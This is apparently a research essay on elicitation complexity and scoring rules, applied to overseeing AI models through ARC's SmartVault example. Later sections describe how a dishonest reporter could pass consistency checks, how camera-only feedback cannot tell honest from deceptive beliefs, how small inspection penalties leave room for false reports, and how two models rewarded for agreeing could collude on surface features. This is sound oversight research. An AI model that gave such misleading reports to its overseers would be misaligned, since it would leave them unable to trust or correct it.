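Report dimension is the number of quantities in a single answer, not the number of parameters in the model that produces it. Frongillo and Kash give the example of a linear classifier with *d* input features, which has *d* + 1 parameters but produces one number for each case. Likewise, a language model may have billions of parameters that determine how it answers every question it might face, but its report dimension is one if it answers each question with a single probability.

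An overseer could therefore replace one long report with many short ones, asking for the probability that the power is on, then for the probability that a camera works if the power is on, and so on. Multiplying twenty such answers gives the probability of one joint outcome. Recovering the whole belief still takes 1,048,575 different questions without an assumption about structure, but the overseer can stop early and ask only about the combinations that matter.

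Short questions have their own problems. The overseer can score a conditional prediction only if the condition comes true, and most combinations of 20 facts never will. The model's answers may also be inconsistent. If the overseer always asks in the same order, any answers between 0 and 1 define a valid joint distribution, but asking in a different order might produce a different distribution.

Language models already answer short questions of this kind, since they give a probability to every possible next token after any text. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) explains that a single answer has fewer free numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, because the model computes all its log-probabilities from a shorter internal vector. The paper also reports that, in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each continuation,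 each row of log-probabilities was close to a weighted sum of a limited set of other rows. The researchers used this pattern to generate a continuation of one prompt by querying the model only on unrelated or even nonsensical prompts.

With enough of this regularity, an overseer could learn the answers to all the questions by asking relatively few of them. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) proved that an algorithm can approximately recover a model's whole distribution over texts if the table is close enough to one built from a few rows. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of those rows, the vocabulary size and the length of the text, while the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length.

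In measurements on the language model OLMo2-1b, the error fell roughly as the number of rows to the power −0.1, much more slowly than the theorem requires. At that rate, halving the error would take about a thousand times as many rows. Even if the error fell fast enough, the algorithm would recover only the probabilities of what the model would write. An overseer who knew exactly how likely the model was to write "The diamond is safe" would still not know what probability the model assigned to the diamond being safe.

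## Summaries that cost more than one number

An overseer may want only a summary of a model's belief, such as how uncertain the model is or how bad the worst cases would be. Even a single-number summary may require a long report. For example, extracting entropy, a common measure of overall uncertainty, requires as many reported quantities as extracting the whole belief.

### The smallest expected loss

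Many summaries have the same form: they are the penalty that a forecaster expects to pay after giving the best possible report. Statisticians call this smallest expected loss the Bayes risk. For the forecaster who gives a probability of 0.7 to the diamond's being in the vault, the best report under squared loss is 0.7 and the Bayes risk is 0.21, which is also the variance. Other losses have other Bayes risks:

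| Loss | Best report | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | Mean | Variance |
| Quantile loss | A quantile, such as the 10th percentile | Expected shortfall, which measures how bad the worst cases are on average |
| Logarithmic score | Whole distribution | Shannon entropy |
| 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one) | Most likely answer | Probability that the most likely answer is wrong |

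Frongillo and Kash proved that if the best report has an elicitation complexity of *k*, the Bayes risk has a complexity of *k* or *k* + 1. The theorem assumes that the class of permitted reports includes the one that combines the best report with the Bayes risk. The upper bound comes from a loss that elicits both together, and the lower bound from an argument about mixtures.

### A loss that elicits both

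Let *L*(*a*, *y*) be the original loss for a report *a* and an outcome *y*. The model now also reports *r*, its own expected loss. Scoring *r* by its squared distance from *L*(*a*, *y*) fails in the same way as the faulty loss for the mean and variance described earlier, because the model could choose a bad *a* whose penalty is easy to predict.

Frongillo and Kash use this loss instead:

*H*(*r*) + *h*(*r*)(*L*(*a*, *y*) − *r*).

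Here *h* is any positive, decreasing function of *r*, and *H* is a function whose slope at *r* is *h*(*r*). To see why it works, let ℓ be the expected value of *L*(*a*, *y*) under the model's belief.

- **Choosing *a*:** For any fixed *r*, the choice of *a* affects only the term *h*(*r*)ℓ. Since *h*(*r*) is positive, the best *a* is the one that makes ℓ smallest, which is the best report under the original loss.
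- **Choosing *r*:** For any fixed *a*, and a smooth *h*, the slope of the expected loss as *r* changes is *h*′(*r*)(ℓ − *r*). Since *h* is decreasing, this slope is negative when *r* is below ℓ and positive when *r* is above it. The best *r* is therefore ℓ.

The best pair is the original best report together with its expected loss, which is the Bayes risk.

If the original loss has an upper limit, a simple choice is *h*(*r*) = *C* − *r*, where *C* is a constant above that limit. The combined loss is then

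*r*²/2 + (*C* − *r*)*L*(*a*, *y*).

If *a* must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome is either −1 or +1, squared loss never exceeds 4, so *C* can be 5. For the forecaster who thinks the two outcomes equally likely, the best *a* is the mean, 0, which gives a squared loss of 1 for either outcome. The combined loss is then 4.5 if the forecaster reports the correct variance, *r* = 1, and 5 if it reports 0 or 2. Changing *a* to 1 while keeping *r* = 1 would raise the expected combined loss to 8.5.

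Frongillo and Kash based this construction on a loss that Fissler and Ziegel designed for expected shortfall. Brehmer's thesis contains a similar result.

### Why the Bayes risk costs at least as much as the best report

Let *p* and *q* be two beliefs with different best reports, and let *s* be the best report for a mixture of them. The expected loss of *s* under the mixture is a weighted average of its expected losses under *p* and under *q*. But *s* can't be the best report for both, so at least one of those expected losses is above its minimum. The Bayes risk of the mixture is therefore higher than the weighted average of the Bayes risks of *p* and *q*.

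Suppose that some other elicitable report determines the Bayes risk, and that *p* and *q* share that report. Then *p* and *q* have the same Bayes risk. By Osband's condition, their mixtures also share the report, so the mixtures have that same Bayes risk too. This contradicts the previous paragraph unless *p* and *q* have the same best report under the original loss. Any two beliefs that share the new report therefore share the original best report, so the new report determines the original one and needs at least *k* numbers.

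This lower bound holds for every class of permitted reports. The Bayes risk takes an extra number unless an overseer could calculate it from the best report. For example, dropping *y*² from squared loss leaves *a*² − 2*ay*. The mean is still the best report, but the Bayes risk is now minus the square of the mean, so one number is enough.

The variance is different because two beliefs can have the same mean but different variances. Frongillo and Kash show that in such cases an identifiable report needs *k* + 1 numbers, if the set of possible beliefs is rich enough. The mean takes one number (*k* = 1), so the variance takes two, matching the earlier count from its two moments.

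### How bad the worst cases are

Expected shortfall is a measure of financial risk. At the 10 per cent level, it is the average loss in the worst tenth of cases. Suppose two portfolios each have a one-in-ten chance of losing at least £1 million. In those cases, one loses £1.2 million on average and the other loses £5 million. Their 10th percentiles are the same, but their expected shortfalls are very different.

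If *y* is the profit, α is the level (here 0.1) and *z* is the report, the relevant loss is

max(*z* − *y*, 0)/α − *z*.

The best *z* is the α-quantile, and the expected loss at that *z* is the expected shortfall. Reporting the quantile takes one number, but the quantile doesn't determine the expected shortfall, which takes two. Fissler and Ziegel had already shown that two numbers are enough, and Frongillo and Kash's theorem shows that one identifiable number is not. An overseer could ask for the same two numbers to find out how much the SmartVault would lose on its worst nights.

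A weighted average of expected shortfalls at *k* different levels takes *k* + 1 numbers: the *k* quantiles and the average itself. Range value at risk averages the results between two quantiles, such as the 5th and 10th percentiles. The theorem doesn't cover this measure because it is a difference between two Bayes risks. Three numbers are enough, but Frongillo and Kash could not say whether fewer would be enough.

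### How uncertain the model is overall

The Shannon entropy of a belief is minus the sum of *p* log *p* over the possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability the model gives each outcome. It is zero when the model is certain and highest when it thinks every outcome is equally likely. It is also the expected logarithmic score of a model that reports its own belief.

The logarithmic score elicits the whole distribution, from which an overseer can calculate the entropy without any extra numbers. In all four classes of permitted reports, eliciting the entropy therefore takes exactly as many numbers as eliciting the whole distribution, which is *N* − 1 for *N* outcomes.

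Suppose there are four places where the diamond might be, and two models disagree about which is the most likely:

| Belief | On the pedestal | Elsewhere in the vault | In a robber's pack | Abroad | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.36 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.36 |
| Even mixture of A and B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.72 |

An overseer who wants only the entropy doesn't need to distinguish A's belief from B's, because both have an entropy of 1.36. But A and B must still give different reports. If they had the same best report, it would also be the best report for the mixture of their beliefs, and the overseer would compute the mixture's entropy as 1.36 instead of 1.72.

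Any two different beliefs with equal entropy must have different reports, because mixing them always raises the entropy. Two beliefs with different entropies must also have different reports, or the overseer could not tell their entropies apart. Every belief therefore needs its own report, so the overseer can't learn how unsure the model is without also learning where it thinks the diamond is. For four outcomes, an identifiable report that distinguishes every belief contains three numbers.

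Suppose a developer asks an AI model, "How uncertain are you overall?" and scores its answer, a single number, against where the diamond turns out to be. No loss of this kind makes the entropy the unique best answer. With four outcomes, an identifiable report of two numbers doesn't help either. The theorem is about scoring rules, so applying it to AI training is an inference, but the result should apply whenever the score depends only on the model's report and one outcome.

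The model might still calculate its entropy and state it truthfully, but not because of the score. It is safer to ask for all the probabilities, score those, and calculate the entropy from them. For twenty yes-or-no facts, that means 1,048,575 numbers, or 39 if the model's belief has the power-supply structure described earlier.

Choosing another formula for uncertainty often makes no difference. Any measure that always rises above the average when two different beliefs are mixed takes as many numbers as the whole distribution. One such measure is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws from the belief would differ. (A loss that sees two independent outcomes can elicit this measure with one number.)

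### How sure the model is of its best answer

The probability of the most likely answer, which Frongillo and Kash call the modal mass, is a measure of uncertainty that needs fewer reported numbers. It is 0.7 for both models in the table but only 0.4 for the mixture of A and B, so no loss elicits it directly.

The most likely answer is easy to elicit when the list of answers is finite. Under 0-1 loss, the expected penalty for naming an answer is 1 minus its probability, so the best report is the most likely answer. The Bayes risk is 1 minus that answer's probability, or 0.3 for each model. The combined loss above therefore elicits the answer and the confidence together. Setting *C* = 1 and replacing *r* with 1 minus the stated confidence gives half the loss that Kong and colleagues use for language models, plus a constant.

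Whether this report counts as two numbers depends on whether one entry may be a label, such as "abroad". Frongillo and Kash discuss the problem in the 2018 version of their paper. The most likely answer is not identifiable. Suppose a function's expected value were zero exactly when "pedestal" was the most likely answer. It would be zero for a model that was certain of the pedestal, and for one that gave the pedestal a probability of 0.7 and abroad 0.3. Because expected values are weighted averages, it would also be zero for a model that was certain the diamond was abroad, which is a contradiction.

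This is why Frongillo and Kash needed the wider class of reports mentioned earlier. In this class, a report can begin with a label from a finite list, as long as some loss elicits the label and the remaining numbers are identifiable among beliefs that share it. Once the label is fixed as "pedestal", for example, the model's confidence is the probability of the pedestal, which is an expected value. The modal mass therefore takes two reported quantities, however many answers there are.

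If labels aren't permitted, reporting the modal mass requires as many numbers as reporting the whole distribution. With four answers, only the uniform belief has a modal mass of 0.25. An identifiable report would have to single out that belief, which takes three equations.

A finite set of labels doesn't reduce the number of quantities needed to report the entropy. The labels can divide the possible beliefs into groups, but at least one group still fills a region with as many dimensions as the full set, and every belief in that region needs its own report.

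### The most likely value on a continuous scale

For a quantity such as temperature, the most likely value, or mode, is the highest point of the probability density. As noted earlier, no loss elicits the mode. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, proved that no finite identifiable report determines it, so asking for other quantities first doesn't solve the problem.

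Their proof uses densities made of separate bumps. Suppose an identifiable report contains one number, and a belief has three bumps of the same shape with weights of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. The mode is at the centre of the first bump, which is the tallest. The report imposes one linear equation on the weights. If the two smaller bumps have the same coefficient in that equation, a belief with weights of 0.36, 0.38 and 0.26 has the same report, but its mode is at the centre of the second bump. If their coefficients differ, some other change to the three weights will satisfy the equation and move the mode.

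For a report of *k* numbers, Dearborn and Frongillo use more than *k* adjustable bumps, so some change to the weights always satisfies all *k* equations. They also start with bumps of similar height, which lets them move the mode before any weight becomes negative. A more careful version of the argument works for mixtures of overlapping bell curves.

One possible way around this is to fix a width and ask for the midpoint of the interval of that width with the highest probability. When this midpoint is unique, a loss that is 0 if the outcome falls inside the reported interval and 1 if it falls outside elicits it. But Dearborn and Frongillo show that no finite identifiable report determines the midpoint either. When the bumps are far enough apart, the midpoint is the same as the mode. So a property can be a single, directly elicitable number and still have infinite complexity when reports must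 be identifiable.

The midpoint is also hard to estimate in practice. In simulations, Dearborn and Frongillo drew 10,000 samples in each of 1,000 trials from a distribution with two peaks of almost equal height. When the interval extended 0.1 or less on either side of its midpoint, the estimate was closer to the true mode than to the other peak in only 424 to 447 trials, depending on the width.

The proof of these results doesn't work if every possible density rises to a single peak and then falls, and the question is still open for such densities. An overseer can avoid the problem by dividing the temperature scale into a fixed, finite set of ranges and asking which is most likely. 0-1 loss works for this question because it has a finite list of answers.

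### Checking a summary and eliciting it

The *n*th central moment is the expected value of (*y* − *m*)ⁿ, where *m* is the mean. The second is the variance. The fourth gives much more weight to values far from the mean, so it helps measure how likely extreme outcomes are.

Two equations are enough to identify the mean *m* together with the fourth central moment *c*, because the expected values of *y* − *m* and (*y* − *m*)⁴ − *c* are both zero exactly when *m* and *c* are correct. The pair also passes Osband's test, since mixing two beliefs that have the same mean and the same fourth central moment changes neither.

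No loss elicits the mean and the *n*th central moment as a pair in general. Frongillo and Kash conjectured in 2015 that eliciting the *n*th central moment takes *n* numbers, and Jia proved it in October 2026 for identifiable reports. Eliciting the moment therefore takes at least *n* − 2 more quantities than the number of equations needed to identify it, and this gap grows without limit as *n* increases. An overseer with a long record of comparable outcomes could check a claimed mean and fourth central moment using two averages. Eliciting the same information from a model, with a loss that uses one outcome at a time, takes four numbers.

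Four are enough because the fourth central moment equals

*x*₄ − 4*mx*₃ + 6*m*²*x*₂ − 3*m*⁴,

where *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ are the expected values of *y*², *y*³ and *y*⁴. Squared loss elicits these three and the mean.

To show that fewer quantities are not enough, Jia starts with an argument from Frongillo and Kash that any elicitable report that determines the fourth central moment also determines the mean. Suppose two beliefs share a report but have means that differ by *d*. Every mixture of the two also shares that report, so every mixture must have the same fourth central moment. If *t* is the weight on one of the beliefs, the term with the highest power of *t* in the mixture's fourth central moment is −3*d*⁴*t*⁴, so the moment can be constant only if *d* is zero.

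Once the overseer knows the mean *m*, the only other quantity it needs is *x*₄ − 4*mx*₃ + 6*m*²*x*₂. This is *x*₄ when the mean is 0 and *x*₄ − 4*x*₃ + 6*x*₂ when the mean is 1. One further number would be enough for any particular mean, but the same loss has to work for every mean, and the combination changes with the mean.

Jia's main step is to study how the Bayes risk changes with the four moments. At each belief, the Bayes risk has a slope with four components, one for each moment. Jia shows that, for a suitable set of beliefs, these slopes form a smooth surface with no more dimensions than the report has numbers. This surface must extend in the direction of every combination of moments that the report determines nearby.

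Since the report always determines the mean, one of those directions represents the mean. Moving along the surface in that direction changes the mean of the corresponding beliefs but not the directions in which the surface extends, so those directions must include the combinations needed for a whole range of means. The combinations for any three different means are independent, and the mean adds a fourth direction. The surface therefore has four dimensions, and the report must contain at least four numbers.

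The theorem applies to beliefs over at least *n* + 1 distinct numerical outcomes, provided the first *n* moments can vary independently. It doesn't require the loss or the report to be smooth. Jia also proves the same bound for reports that aren't identifiable, if both are smooth. Similar results hold for skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is and takes three numbers, and for kurtosis (the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance), which takes four. Jia discloses that OpenAI's Codex helped formulate the problem, develop the argument and check the proof.

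All these counts assume that the loss compares each report with a single outcome. Using several independent outcomes can sometimes reduce the count, as with the variance. The counts don't limit how much data or memory an estimation method needs.

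## Asking only for what a decision needs

An overseer who has to choose between a few actions may not need to know the model's whole belief. Suppose the owner of the SmartVault can do nothing, send a guard or call the police. The loss from each action depends on what has happened, and the owner wants the action with the lowest expected loss under the model's belief. This divides the possible beliefs into three groups, one for each action. The model only has to report which group its belief falls in, because any two beliefs in the same group lead to the same choice.

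The model can report an action and be scored by the loss that action turns out to cause. Its best report is then the action with the lowest expected loss.

### A 99 per cent threshold

Suppose the overseer will carry out a plan only if the probability that it is safe exceeds 0.99. The model answers yes or no, with these penalties:

| Answer | Plan is safe | Plan is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 100 |
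| No | 1 | 1 |

If the model gives safety a probability of *p*, its expected loss is 100(1 − *p*) for answering yes and 1 for answering no. Yes is better exactly when *p* is above 0.99. The expected loss for yes is 0.5 when *p* is 0.995 and 3 when *p* is 0.97. This is a version of the "abstain" loss that Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014) describe in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, which lets a system decline to answer for a fixed penalty. They suggest using it in medical diagnosis, where calling in a doctor may be better than guessing.

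The answer is one bit, however many facts the belief covers. If it covers 20 facts, the plan may be safe in some of the 1,048,576 joint outcomes and unsafe in the rest, and *p* is the total probability of the safe ones. The model still has to work out *p*, but it doesn't have to report the 1,048,575 numbers needed to specify the full belief.

Some decision rules don't correspond to any table of losses. *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2021) describes a forecaster who should announce sun if its probability is at least 3/4, and otherwise whichever of rain and snow is more likely. No loss elicits this announcement. For the forecaster to switch from rain to sun at 3/4, the expected losses of those two announcements must differ by a multiple of the probability of sun minus 3/4, and the same is true of snow and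 sun. The difference between the expected losses for rain and snow then depends only on the probability of sun, so minimizing expected loss can't select the more likely of the two. An overseer can instead ask whether the probability of sun is at least 3/4 and, separately, whether rain is more likely than snow, because each of these questions has a loss that elicits its answer.

### Why training needs real numbers

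Training a model directly on yes-or-no answers is hard. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a model's parameters slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. A slight change usually leaves a yes-or-no answer, and therefore the loss, the same, so there is no direction to follow. Developers instead train the model to produce real numbers, score them with a smooth or convex loss, called a surrogate loss, and use a link to turn them into an answer. A surrogate loss is consistent if, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the same choices as minimising the original loss.

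One real number is enough for the threshold decision. The model can report *p* under squared loss, and the link answers yes if the report is above 0.99. Other decisions can need many more numbers. Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner define a property's convex elicitation complexity as its elicitation complexity when reports are restricted to those a convex loss can elicit, the class that Frongillo and Kash left as an open problem. This complexity is a lower bound on how many numbers a consistent convex surrogate needs.

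Ramaswamy and Agarwal prove two upper limits on how many numbers a model needs to report. The first is *N* − 1 for *N* possible outcomes, which is always enough to report the whole belief. The second depends on the table of losses, and it implies that a choice among *k* options never needs more than *k* − 1 numbers. The model reports a weight for each option, with the weights adding up to 1, and its loss is the weighted average of the options' losses. The best report puts all the weight on the best option. A choice among ten actions therefore takes at most nine numbers, even if the belief covers 20 facts.

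Sometimes fewer quantities are enough. Suppose the owner has to decide how many guards to send, and the loss is the absolute difference between the number sent and the number needed. The best choice is the median of the number needed, which absolute loss elicits with one real number, however many guards are available.

### Counting the numbers a choice needs

Finocchiaro and colleagues prove lower bounds by showing that a short report makes many beliefs indistinguishable. Suppose a report *u* of *d* numbers is the best one for a belief *p*, and the loss is smooth and convex. The argument then has three steps:

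1. At *u*, the expected loss has a slope of zero in each of the *d* directions. Each of these slopes is an average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so *p* satisfies *d* linear equations.
2. Any other belief that satisfies the same equations also gives a slope of zero at *u*. Because the loss is convex, *u* is a best report for that belief too.
3. All of these beliefs share the report *u*, so the link gives them the same answer.

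The paper calls the set of beliefs that satisfy the equations a *d*-flat. If the loss has a kink at *u*, an outcome may have several possible slopes there, but we can choose one for each outcome so that the chosen slopes average to zero. So if every *d*-flat through *p* includes beliefs for which *p*'s best option is not best, the report needs more than *d* numbers.

Suppose a model has to name the most likely of three places where the diamond might be. The possible beliefs form a triangle, and a 1-flat through a point inside the triangle contains a line that runs all the way across it. The beliefs for which "pedestal" is a best answer form a region with a corner at the belief that gives each place a probability of one third. Any line through this corner leaves the region, so one number is not enough. By the same argument, naming the most likely of *n* outcomes takes *n* − 1 numbers, as many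 as reporting the whole belief.

A model may need to report far fewer numbers if it can decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 1/2 for declining, so declining is best when no outcome has a probability above 1/2. *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2022) describes a convex loss for this problem that uses log₂ *n* numbers, rounded up, for *n* outcomes. Each outcome has a code made of 1s and −1s. For four outcomes, the codes are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each reported number is multiplied by the matching entry in the true outcome's code, and the loss is 1 minus the smallest product, or 0 if that is negative. The loss is 0 for reporting the right code, 2 for a wrong code and 1 for all zeros. These values are twice the original penalties, and for every belief, at least one of these reports minimizes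 the expected loss.

This loss has kinks. The best known smooth loss for the same task needs *n* − 1 numbers, according to *An Embedding Framework for Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2019).

| Choice among *n* outcomes | Real numbers needed with a convex loss | For 20 yes-or-no facts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an event passes a probability threshold | 1 | 1 |
| A level on an ordered scale, where the cost is the distance from the right level | 1 | 1 |
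| The most likely outcome | *n* − 1 | 1,048,575 |
| The most likely outcome, or declining if none exceeds 1/2 | At most log₂ *n*, rounded up | At most 20 |

With three outcomes, Finocchiaro and colleagues show that declining takes exactly two numbers. The beliefs for which declining is best form a smaller triangle inside the triangle of all beliefs, with its corners at the midpoints of the larger one's sides. Within the large triangle, any line through the centre extends outside the small one, so one number is too few. They also prove that the variance takes two numbers under a convex loss. Expected shortfall takes at least two. No convex loss elicits it together with its quantile, and they conjecture that expected shortfall takes at least three.

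### Using fewer numbers anyway

Developers often use shorter reports than these results require. *Trading off Consistency and Dimensionality of Convex Surrogates for the Mode* (Nueve, Kimpara and colleagues, 2024) studies the errors that can result. Suppose four outcomes are the corners of a square, and the model reports a point in the square under squared loss. Its best report is the average of the corners, weighted by their probabilities. A model split evenly between two opposite corners reports the centre, and so does a model split evenly between the other two. The link has to assign one outcome to the centre, and one of these models gives that outcome zero probability.

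Nueve and colleagues call this a hallucination, and they prove that for some beliefs it happens whenever a method of this kind uses fewer than *n* − 1 numbers. They advise against such methods in medicine and law unless a human is involved. But the beliefs that cause hallucinations may be rare. If one corner of the square has a probability above 1/2, the average is always closest to that corner, so the link gives the right outcome. They prove similar guarantees for other shapes when the most likely outcome is likely enough. They also show how to rank all *n* outcomes correctly with reports of *n*/2 numbers, by training on roughly *n*² separate problems, which can run in parallel.

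### ARC's case for narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues argue in an appendix that overseers could use narrow questions to define a goal for a very powerful AI system. Narrow questions are the straightforward ones described earlier, which have an unambiguous right answer. "How good are the consequences of this action?" isn't narrow, because judging the far future may require concepts that people don't yet have.

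In their alternative, the overseer asks how each action the AI is considering would affect them over the next day, then picks the future self they would most like to hand the decision to. If one future self missed a meal and another didn't, the overseer would probably choose the one who had eaten. That person chooses a later self in the same way, and the AI predicts each choice. After many steps, the AI takes the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

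The questions at each step are about ordinary things, such as whether people are safe and whether the cameras show what is there. The overseer needs to know whether the people on camera look happy for the usual reasons or for some other reason, such as fake footage or actors. Christiano and colleagues don't require the AI to say which other reason. By analogy with the decision problems above, the answer only has to place what happened in one of two groups.

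The AI also doesn't need to know much about what people in the distant future will want. It has to keep people safe and acquire resources they can use once they have decided what they want. The argument assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI pursues complex plans. It also assumes that people are content to have AI systems wait while humans work out what is good, and that both people and the AI can reason competently about the basics. Small errors might build up along the chain, but Christiano and colleagues point out that people already run this risk, since each day's choices affect who they become.

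Manipulation that nobody notices is a more difficult problem. Suppose someone watches a ten-second advertisement and, five years later, decides to devote their life to making paperclips. No question about the first 24 hours would reveal anything wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many futures that look equally good in advance, such as ones in which the person saw different advertisements. If almost all the other future selves dislike the paperclip outcome, the AI should not count it as a success. The AI would then have to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, which may be harder than ELK. The comparison can also mislead. If people can think clearly only in ordinary air, then the future with sane people would be the exception among futures with many different atmospheres. Christiano and colleagues present this as a rough proposal that needs much more work.

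### What a narrow answer leaves out

A narrow answer is useful only if the overseer knows in advance which decision matters. At a threshold of 0.99, "no" could mean a probability of 0.98 or 0. If a failure turns out to be ten times as bad as the overseer thought, the threshold rises to 0.999, and an earlier "yes" no longer shows that the probability is high enough. Asking for the probability itself avoids this problem because the overseer can compare it with any threshold. But the probability isn't enough when new information arrives. An overseer who knows only that the diamond has a 0.7 chance of being in place can't update that number on learning that the camera is broken, because the update depends on how the two facts are related in the model's belief.

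Preparing for every possible decision requires the whole belief. If two beliefs differ, they give some event different probabilities, such as 0.4 and 0.6, and a yes-or-no decision about that event with a threshold of 0.5 separates them. The answers to all such decisions together therefore determine the whole belief. A short list of decisions still requires few reported quantities. A hundred yes-or-no decisions take at most a hundred bits, or a hundred real numbers under a convex loss. The number of quantities is more of a concern for a general-purpose system, whose developers can't list its decisions in advance. It could also affect ARC's proposal. Although the questions there are narrow, the overseer might have to ask a great many of them to compare all the futures the AI is considering.

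A yes-or-no answer is also hard to check. If a model reports probabilities, an overseer who later sees the outcomes can check whether about 70 per cent of the plans rated 0.7 were safe. With yes-or-no answers, the overseer can check only whether at least 99 per cent of the approved plans were safe. If the overseer drops every plan that gets a "no", they may never find out whether those answers were right.

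Longer reports also let the overseer look for inconsistencies. Christiano and colleagues consider one check that uses the model's joint distribution over four facts, including whether someone tampered with the camera and whether the diamond is safe. That takes 15 numbers, and they describe how a dishonest reporter might still pass. An overseer could instead keep the short answer and have two AI models debate whether it is right.

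## Feedback that sees only part of the world

The counts so far assume that the overseer eventually sees which outcome occurred. In the SmartVault, the overseer sees only the camera footage. A longer report can't make up for this, because the loss can depend only on the report and what the overseer observes.

### Two beliefs with the same picture

Suppose the vault can be in one of three states, and two models hold different beliefs about them:

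| State | Camera shows | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Diamond | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Diamond stolen, camera fooled | Diamond | 0.3 | 0 |
| Diamond stolen in plain view | Empty pedestal | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both models give a probability of 0.9 to the camera's showing the diamond. If *L* is the loss, both therefore expect any report *r* to cost

0.9*L*(*r*, diamond) + 0.1*L*(*r*, empty pedestal).

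Any report that is best for A is also best for B, whether the report is one number, a million numbers or an essay. If the overseer asked for all three probabilities and scored the sum of the first two against the picture, A's expected loss would be the same whether it reported its own belief, B's belief or (0, 0.9, 0.1), under which the diamond is certainly gone. A belief about three states has two free numbers, and scoring against the picture can elicit only one of them.

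Asking for less than the full belief doesn't help. No loss on the picture elicits even the probability that the diamond is safe, because that probability is 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, and both make the same prediction about the picture. The overseer can't elicit the most likely state either. A model with the belief (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) also makes that prediction, but its most likely state is that someone has stolen the diamond and fooled the camera.

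### The rank condition

In general, let *M* be a matrix with a row for each observation the overseer might make and a column for each state. Each entry is the probability of that observation in that state. In the camera example, the columns are (1, 0) for a safe diamond, (1, 0) for a fooled camera and (0, 1) for a theft in plain view.

Multiplying *M* by a belief *p* gives *Mp*, the probabilities of the possible observations. Expected loss depends on the belief only through *Mp*, so no loss can separate two beliefs *p* and *p*′ if *M*(*p* − *p*′) = 0. The difference between A's belief and B's is (−0.3, 0.3, 0), and *M* maps it to zero because the first two columns of *M* are identical.

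If any belief over *N* states is possible, the overseer can elicit the whole belief if and only if *M* has rank *N*, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank is only *k*, the feedback can elicit *k* − 1 of the belief's *N* − 1 free numbers but not the other *N* − *k*. The camera's matrix has rank 2, so its feedback can elicit one of the two free numbers.

The columns can all differ and still fail this test. Suppose the camera always shows the diamond when it is safe, never shows it when it is gone, and shows it half the time when the camera is faulty. A model that assigns probability 1 to a fault then predicts the same 50% chance of seeing the diamond as a model that assigns probability 1/2 to the diamond being safe and 1/2 to it being gone, with the camera working in both cases.

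The condition also means the overseer needs at least as many possible observations as there are states. Twenty yes-or-no facts give 1,048,576 states. Video footage can easily differ in more ways than that, but the differences have to depend on the facts in question.

The same condition applies when machine-learning researchers train classifiers on unreliable labels. *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (2021) calls a labelling process "reconstructible" if a learner can calculate the probabilities of the true labels from those of the unreliable ones. Suppose a labeller chooses among three labels, makes a mistake with probability *e*, and picks each of the two wrong labels equally often. The process is reconstructible unless *e* is 2/3, because then all three labels are equally likely whatever the true label is. Even a labeller who is always wrong is useful, because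 the learner can correct for a known pattern of errors. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) shows how to build suitable losses using a matrix that reverses the effect of *M*.

### Random inspection

An overseer can also raise the rank by occasionally looking inside. Suppose that after the model reports, a guard opens the vault with probability *q* and finds out which of the three states it is in. On those nights, the overseer takes the difference between each reported probability and the truth (1 for the actual state and 0 for the others), squares it and adds up the results. On other nights the loss is zero. If the model believes *p* and reports *r*, its expected loss is

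*q* × (a constant + the sum of (*rᵢ* − *pᵢ*)² over the three states).

The constant depends only on the belief, so for any *q* above zero, the true belief is the unique best report. The full belief can therefore be elicited in principle.

But the incentive shrinks as *q* does. If A reports B's belief, its expected loss rises by 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 on a night with an inspection, or 0.18*q* overall. That is 0.018 if the guard inspects one night in ten, and 0.00018 if one in a thousand. A slight advantage from the false report could outweigh so small a penalty. The overseer could divide the loss by *q* to restore the 0.18, but with one inspection in a thousand nights, the largest penalty would rise from 2 to 2,000.

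Employers who pay people to label data face the same problem. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Spot Check Equivalence* that harsh enough punishments can make up for rare checks, but that in most real applications payments can't be negative. In one of their examples, two workers compete for a prize, and the prize needed to motivate a given effort is proportional to √(σ² + 1), where σ² measures the noise in their scores from incomplete checking. Checking more of the work reduces σ², and reducing it from 3 to 0 halves the prize needed.

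*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students who grade each other's essays. With some probability, a teaching assistant also grades the essay, and the grader's reward depends on how well the two grades agree. Otherwise the grader gets a fixed reward. If checks are frequent enough to make reading the essay worth the effort, careful and honest grading is the best strategy whatever the other students do.

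An alternative called peer prediction rewards students for agreeing with one another, but they can agree by grading on something easy to see, such as length. Similarly, two AI models rewarded for agreeing about the vault could both describe what the camera shows. Gao and colleagues found that combining peer prediction with teaching assistants' checks required more checks than the checks alone. Xu and colleagues reply that this result depends on several assumptions, including a simple choice between high and low effort. In simulations they cite, workers could vary their effort continuously, and when effort was reasonably high, peer prediction was about as sensitive to changes in it as checking 20 per cent of tasks.

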